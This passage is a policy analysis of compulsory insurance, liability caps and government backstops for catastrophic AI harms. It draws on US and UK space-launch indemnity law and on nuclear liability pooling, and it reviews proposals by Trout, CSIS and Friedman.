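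There is still a case for focusing compulsory insurance on harm to third parties. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that companies already have a commercial reason to avoid harming their customers, because customers can leave. People who never bought the product don't have that influence.

### The same calculation for an AI model

To set an AI developer's insurance in the same way, a regulator would have to fill in a table like the one for the invented launch, starting with a list of possible accidents. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 55 threats, from hallucination to self-spreading "AI worms". Many of these overlap, so a regulator who added up all 55 probabilities would count some accidents twice. For example, two kinds of prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile instructions take over a model, nearly always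 occur together for insurance purposes.

The regulator would also need to know how often each accident happens. A launch is a single event, so "one in 10 million" has a clear meaning. A model may run for months and answer billions of requests, so the regulator would have to choose a unit, such as a year of operation. As with expected casualties, the regulator would have little history to use, and developers replace their models so often that one model's record may be a poor guide to the next.

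Insurers also rely on most of their customers not having an accident at the same time. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, an insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, and it would get more than 25 in fewer than one year in 10,000. If the businesses all use the same model and any fault affects all of them at once, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in claims in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the second insurer needs enough money to cover the $1 billion year.

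The last missing input is an upper bound on the loss, and there is no agreed one for AI. The British consultation used the destruction of an oil rig, at £4.5 billion, as the worst accident it could reasonably assume. The MPL formula does not need an upper bound because it ignores anything rarer than its threshold, but whoever pays for the losses it leaves out does need one. An attack on a power grid, or a pathogen designed with a model's help, could cost far more than an oil rig.

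A legislature could still choose an amount without these inputs. After all, the FAA picked its threshold partly so that the resulting amount would not be zero. A fixed amount would guarantee victims some compensation, but it would not be an estimate of how dangerous a model is.

### Trout's case for compulsory insurance

Trout's 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent proposes a version of this for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for these events, and victims could claim only from the developer, not from its suppliers or customers. This exclusive liability avoids long disputes about who was responsible and stops several companies from having to insure the same risk. Launch law achieves something similar by covering everyone involved under one policy.

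Trout would also cap the developer's liability. This need not leave victims worse off, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. If a developer with $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, victims get at most $10 billion under unlimited liability without insurance. With a $50 billion cap and compulsory insurance up to that cap, they get $50 billion. Trout thinks that a cap far above $200 billion would not make developers more careful and would only reduce how much frontier development they do. He does not test this claim, and some people would consider that reduction a benefit.

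Insurance would have to be compulsory because a developer too poor to pay the damages it might owe has little reason to buy it. Trout adds that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium would make them pay for that danger now, whatever they believe about it.

He also expects insurers to make AI safer, as he thinks they did in nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect plants, and the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the nuclear regulator, which led to the firing of the utility's two top executives. But the institute's power depended partly on being able to report problems to a regulator.

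In the 2025 paper, Trout examines more generally when insurance reduces accidents. Insured companies may take less care because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by inspecting companies, charging riskier ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout finds that frontier AI has several problems insurers could help correct, including fierce competition and overconfident founders, but he does not expect the market to produce the right kind of insurance on its own.

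Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement for catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer for the few major developers. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, so that each developer would share the cost of the others' accidents and have a reason to watch them. He would not let a developer rely on an insurer that it owns and that covers only itself, since the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund the paper.

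Forming a mutual insurer would not make AI developers' losses independent of one another. If the members used similar training methods, the same flaw could appear in several of their models. With only a few members, the mutual also could not spread a large loss very far.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which draws its lessons from cybersecurity. In earlier work, Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham described insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. A single AI insurer would have no rivals to undercut, but it could still mistake paperwork for safety, especially if nobody knows how to measure the risk. Cybersecurity is also arguably a closer match for AI than nuclear power is, because software changes quickly and attackers adapt.

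The FAA reviews the safety of each launch and calculates the required insurance from much of the same analysis. Commercial launch's good safety record is therefore weak evidence that insurers made launches safer.

### What insurers cover now

Leung and colleagues compared their 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. They found that some insurers now cover specific AI problems. Munich Re concentrates on models whose performance worsens over time, Armilla on hallucination and wider AI liability, and Coalition on deepfakes and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Because the study relied partly on marketing material, it probably overstates how much these policies would pay.

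Many older policies do not mention AI, so it is unclear whether they would cover a loss involving it. Some insurers are settling the question by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard insurance forms, has published generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

Leung and colleagues place a few risks outside ordinary private insurance. The one they consider truly new is the failure of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many businesses depend. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon similarly says insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but could not readily price a mistake by an AI provider that hit many companies at once.

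These gaps would cause trouble if Congress copied the launch statute word for word. The statute lowers the ceiling on required insurance when insurers offer less cover at a reasonable cost, so if they offered hardly any for AI catastrophes, a developer could meet the requirement with almost no insurance. The FAA's advisory committee has also complained that the agency has no clear definition of "reasonable". To prevent such a low requirement, Congress would have to either drop the exception and accept that some developers might be unable to get a licence, or require another form of security, such as money held in escrow.

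## Who pays for losses above the insurance

American launch law divides the cost of an accident into three layers. The operator's insurance pays first. Section 50915 of Title 51 of the U.S. Code, *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, then allows the federal government to pay third-party claims above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. The operator is responsible for anything beyond that.

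The ceiling rises with inflation, but the statute does not name a price index. GAO estimated the ceiling at $3.1 billion in 2017. US consumer prices have risen by about a third since then, so it is probably around $4 billion now, and lower published figures are often older estimates.

The cover also pays claims against the launch company's customers and contractors and, for now, its passengers. It applies only to licensed flights, not to test flights under an experimental permit, and it excludes harm from the operator's wilful misconduct. Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield (2025) point out in *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* that the cover also excludes work in orbit, such as moving a satellite or docking with a space station.

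The government's share starts at the first dollar in two situations. The first is when the insurance policy excludes the claim and the exclusion is usual for that kind of policy. The second, under the launch rules in the eCFR, is when the claim falls after the required policy period ends.

### A promise that needs a vote

The statute sets no money aside, so unless Congress has already voted the funds, it has to pass a law after the accident to provide them. Once a court ruling suggests that claims may exceed the insurance, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. If the plan needs new money, the Senate must consider it within 60 days of continuous session and can debate it for at most ten hours. The section sets no such timetable for the House, and neither chamber has to approve the plan.

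The ceiling on payments rises with inflation, but the $1.5 billion limit on a single compensation plan does not. After a very large accident, Congress would have to provide any amount above that limit some other way.

According to Tolliver and colleagues, insurers have long assumed the government would pay for losses above the insurance. Nobody had claimed such a payment by 2015, and a later claim is unlikely given the safety record of licensed launches.

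The cover has an expiry date, which Congress has moved six times since 2000. The latest change, in a December 2024 defence bill, moved it from September 2025 to September 2028, SpaceNews reported. The cover has lapsed twice, at the end of 2012 and the end of 2013, and each time Congress took about two weeks to renew it. The deadline applies to the licence application, so a company that files a complete application by 30 September 2028 keeps the cover for later flights under that licence.

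Operators pay nothing for this protection. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal law bars launch fees unless Congress specifically authorizes them. A June 2025 Senate proposal for a fee on each launch earmarked the money for AST and airspace upgrades, not for this protection.

By the FAA's own arithmetic, the cover is worth very little on average. The agency sets the insurance so that a larger loss has a probability of no more than about one in 10 million. If the government pays at most $3.1 billion, its expected cost is no more than

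$3.1 billion × 1/10,000,000 = $310 per launch.

For all 154 launches that US companies made in 2024, that comes to less than $50,000. This estimate holds only if the maximum probable loss (MPL) is below the $500 million ceiling on insurance and the modelling is right. The FAA's *CSLCA Section 102 Report to Congress* (2021) acknowledges that the accuracy of the MPL directly affects the chance that the government will have to pay. Operators gain protection from a loss that could ruin them.

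### The same accident in two countries

The hypothetical launch carried $150 million of insurance. The table shows who would pay for two possible losses from it, assuming that Congress votes the full amount, that the ceiling is GAO's figure of $3.1 billion, and that the British indemnity limit is $150 million, the same as the insurance.

| Who pays | US, $900 million loss | US, $5 billion loss | UK, $900 million loss | UK, $5 billion loss |
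|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Government | $750 million | $3.1 billion | $750 million | $4.85 billion |
| Operator | Nothing | $1.75 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

The American operator would owe $3.35 billion of the larger loss if Congress approved only a $1.5 billion plan, and $4.85 billion if Congress approved nothing. Few launch companies could pay that. A company too poor to pay the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof, and its victims receive no compensation for the part it can't pay.

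Under British law, the operator is strictly liable for the whole loss and must repay the government for claims the government has to meet, unless the licence sets an indemnity limit. The government bears any loss above that limit. A foreign state would claim from the British government, which could recover from the operator only up to the limit. For victims in the UK, section 35 of the Space Industry Act 2018 has the government pay whatever a cap on the operator's liability leaves unpaid.

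The Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025 made the limit compulsory from 18 February 2026, but licences were already understood to include one. Parallel Parliament's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Bill* (2024) records a debate on an earlier version of the bill, in which this was said of all spaceflight operator licences issued by then.

The amount of the cap is less settled. In ISS Tracker's *UK caps launch liability in timely boost for nascent domestic market*, the space lawyer Joanne Wheeler puts it at €60 million and expects it to change, but two recent launch licences set it at £10.5 million. For satellites, CMS's *Operating an orbital object in the UK* describes a cap that depends on the risk of the activity, as the launch caps also do.

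### The layer that launch law lacks

Most AI proposals copy nuclear power because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has a layer of coverage that the industry pays for jointly. Each American reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors owe up to $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, that comes to about $15 billion, plus a surcharge of up to 5%, according to Tolliver and colleagues. The owners pay only after an accident, so the money does not sit idle. Because they share the payment, each owner has a reason to care how carefully the others operate.

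For large commercial reactors, the Act caps liability at these two layers and commits Congress only to consider further compensation after an accident. That commitment is about as firm as the one in launch law. Tolliver and colleagues describe unlimited government cover above the two layers, which overstates what the Act provides for these reactors. No American accident has come close to exceeding the two layers. Insurers paid $71 million over Three Mile Island, the costliest accident so far.

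SpaceX makes about five out of six American launches, so if launch companies contributed to a joint layer by number of flights, SpaceX would mostly be insuring itself. A joint layer suits frontier AI better because several of the developers are large. Five of them could match the nuclear pool by promising $3 billion each.

### Proposals for an AI backstop

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover developers directly. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. Trout wants the fee to depend on the risk, unlike the government's indemnity fee in the nuclear scheme. That fee depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce it by running the plant more safely.

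A government agency would assign a cost to each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. If they put the chance that a training run leads to a $1 trillion disaster at one in 10,000, that risk would add $100 million to the fee.

Developers would want to understate the danger. Trout proposes paying respondents for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who expects enough of the others to be honest. The agency could also ignore a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. These measures might well get experts to reveal what they believe, but they cannot ensure that experts are right about disasters that have never happened.

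The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would give more money to those with many contributors. Trout also wants the scheme to have an expiry date or to shift more of the risk back to developers over time.

A 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress prepare a backstop now but set its size only after a national database of AI incidents has produced some figures on losses (*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Private insurance would pay first, then an industry pool, then the government.

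CSIS is mainly worried about businesses that use AI. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, and the specialist policies that cover it pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a private market for AI coverage to grow, as one did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if it does, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. CSIS may be right about the payments, but a guarantee can make companies less careful even if nobody ever claims on it.

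CSIS also wants Congress to define the trigger in advance by specifying which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. It cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack counted as an act of war and did not settle the $1.4 billion dispute until January 2024. This is less of a problem under launch law because the cover is tied to a licensed flight. An AI licence could at least identify the activity the government had agreed to cover, though a court would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm.

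*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) proposes combining a mutual insurer owned by the developers with shared industry liability and a government layer on top. Its contributors come from insurers and from AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not all endorse every claim. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, could add a little more cover. They supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, because investors have to put up the whole amount in advance.

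Trout and colleagues argue that the government already insures AI developers for free, because it cannot credibly refuse to help the victims of a disaster or rescue a critical industry. If it agrees to terms beforehand, it can require premiums, security measures and disclosure in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of what models can do. American launch law imposes some conditions of this kind, since a company must pass a safety review to receive government cover, but the company pays no premium.

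None of these proposals works out how large the layers should be. The blueprint's chapter on catastrophes gives $500 million and $13 billion as the layers for nuclear power, and labels the proportions in its AI diagram illustrative. CSIS nevertheless attributes AI figures to the blueprint: roughly $500 million for private cover and the low tens of billions for an industry pool.

### Making the industry pay instead

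The model bill that Tsalidis wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, offers developers no state cover, sets no cap on damages, and does not require them to carry insurance. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. If several frontier developers had contributed to the AI model, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. Contracts that shift the cost to customers would be void.

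This helps victims if at least one contributor can pay, but not if a single developer built the model and goes bankrupt.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for all the damage it causes, all the other frontier developers cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them is. Suppose a model causes $100 billion of damage and its developer can pay $40 billion. The others would owe the remaining $60 billion, and one that accounted for a quarter of their combined risk would owe $15 billion. Many US states already do something similar for insurance companies, through guaranty funds that cover claims when a member insurer becomes insolvent.

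Friedman hopes that developers would then watch each other and share safety tools, and he suggests an antitrust exemption so they could agree on safety practices. He sees a drawback in waiting for bankruptcy, because the failing company might be close to a safety breakthrough, or a less careful rival might buy its assets. He therefore considers letting the other developers pay earlier, perhaps as a loan that the responsible company must repay.

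The scheme depends on courts finding the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges. It also assumes that the other developers could still pay. A catastrophe that bankrupted one developer could easily reduce the value of the rest, especially if their models had the same flaw.

### Does AI need state cover?

Congress adopted the launch cover to help a small industry that said it could not grow without it. The cover is still in place thirty-eight years later, although SpaceX now dominates the world launch market. Price-Anderson has lasted even longer. Congress would probably keep renewing an AI backstop too, even if it had an expiry date.

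The infant-industry argument for government coverage is weak for AI. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that tech companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Companies that can spend that much can bear far more than $150 million of damage. Specialist AI firms have fewer resources. OpenAI's insurance reportedly stops at roughly $300 million, according to CSIS, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds. This suggests that developers have trouble getting enough insurance, but it doesn't show that they are poor. If the government covers their losses at all, it should cover only the part above several billion dollars.

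The launch companies also cited foreign competition, and some of their rivals do have unlimited state cover. The nearest AI equivalent that CSIS describes is in China, where guidelines issued in March 2026 call for a national risk-reserve system to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI. China's main state insurer already sells policies for copyright and reputation claims over AI-generated content. These measures could help Chinese businesses adopt AI, but they fall far short of a state promise to pay for a catastrophe caused by an AI developer.

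The effect on safety depends on where the state cover starts and what it costs. Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion, and its model has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing $100 billion of damage. A $20 million precaution would halve that chance:

- Society would save $50 million a year on average, so the precaution is worth taking.
- The developer would save only $5 million, because it would never pay more than the first $10 billion. It has no financial reason to take the precaution.
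- Free state cover above $10 billion would leave the developer's saving at $5 million. Free cover above $1 billion would reduce it to $500,000.
- If the developer paid a fee that matched the expected cost of the $90 billion above its own share, the precaution would lower the fee by $45 million. Together with the $5 million, that gives the developer the full saving of $50 million.

So free cover for losses larger than a company could pay does not make its incentives much worse, since bankruptcy already protects it from those losses. Friedman makes a similar point about judgment-proof companies. Cover that starts lower does weaken the company's incentives, and the American launch cover can start at a few million dollars. This matters less for rockets because the FAA checks each operator's safety against numerical limits. An AI regulator without such limits would have to rely more on the fee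 to give developers a reason to be careful, and setting the right fee depends on an accurate estimate of the risk.

Some losses would be too large for any of these schemes to cover. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The whole nuclear pool would cover about 0.1% of that, and a pathogen designed with a model's help could be worse. Trout concedes that if a disaster threatened human survival, the government would be unable to pay damages too. His fee could still discourage developers from taking such a risk, because they would pay it before training the model. But it would not compensate anyone afterwards, so the regulator would also need the power to refuse permission for the training run.
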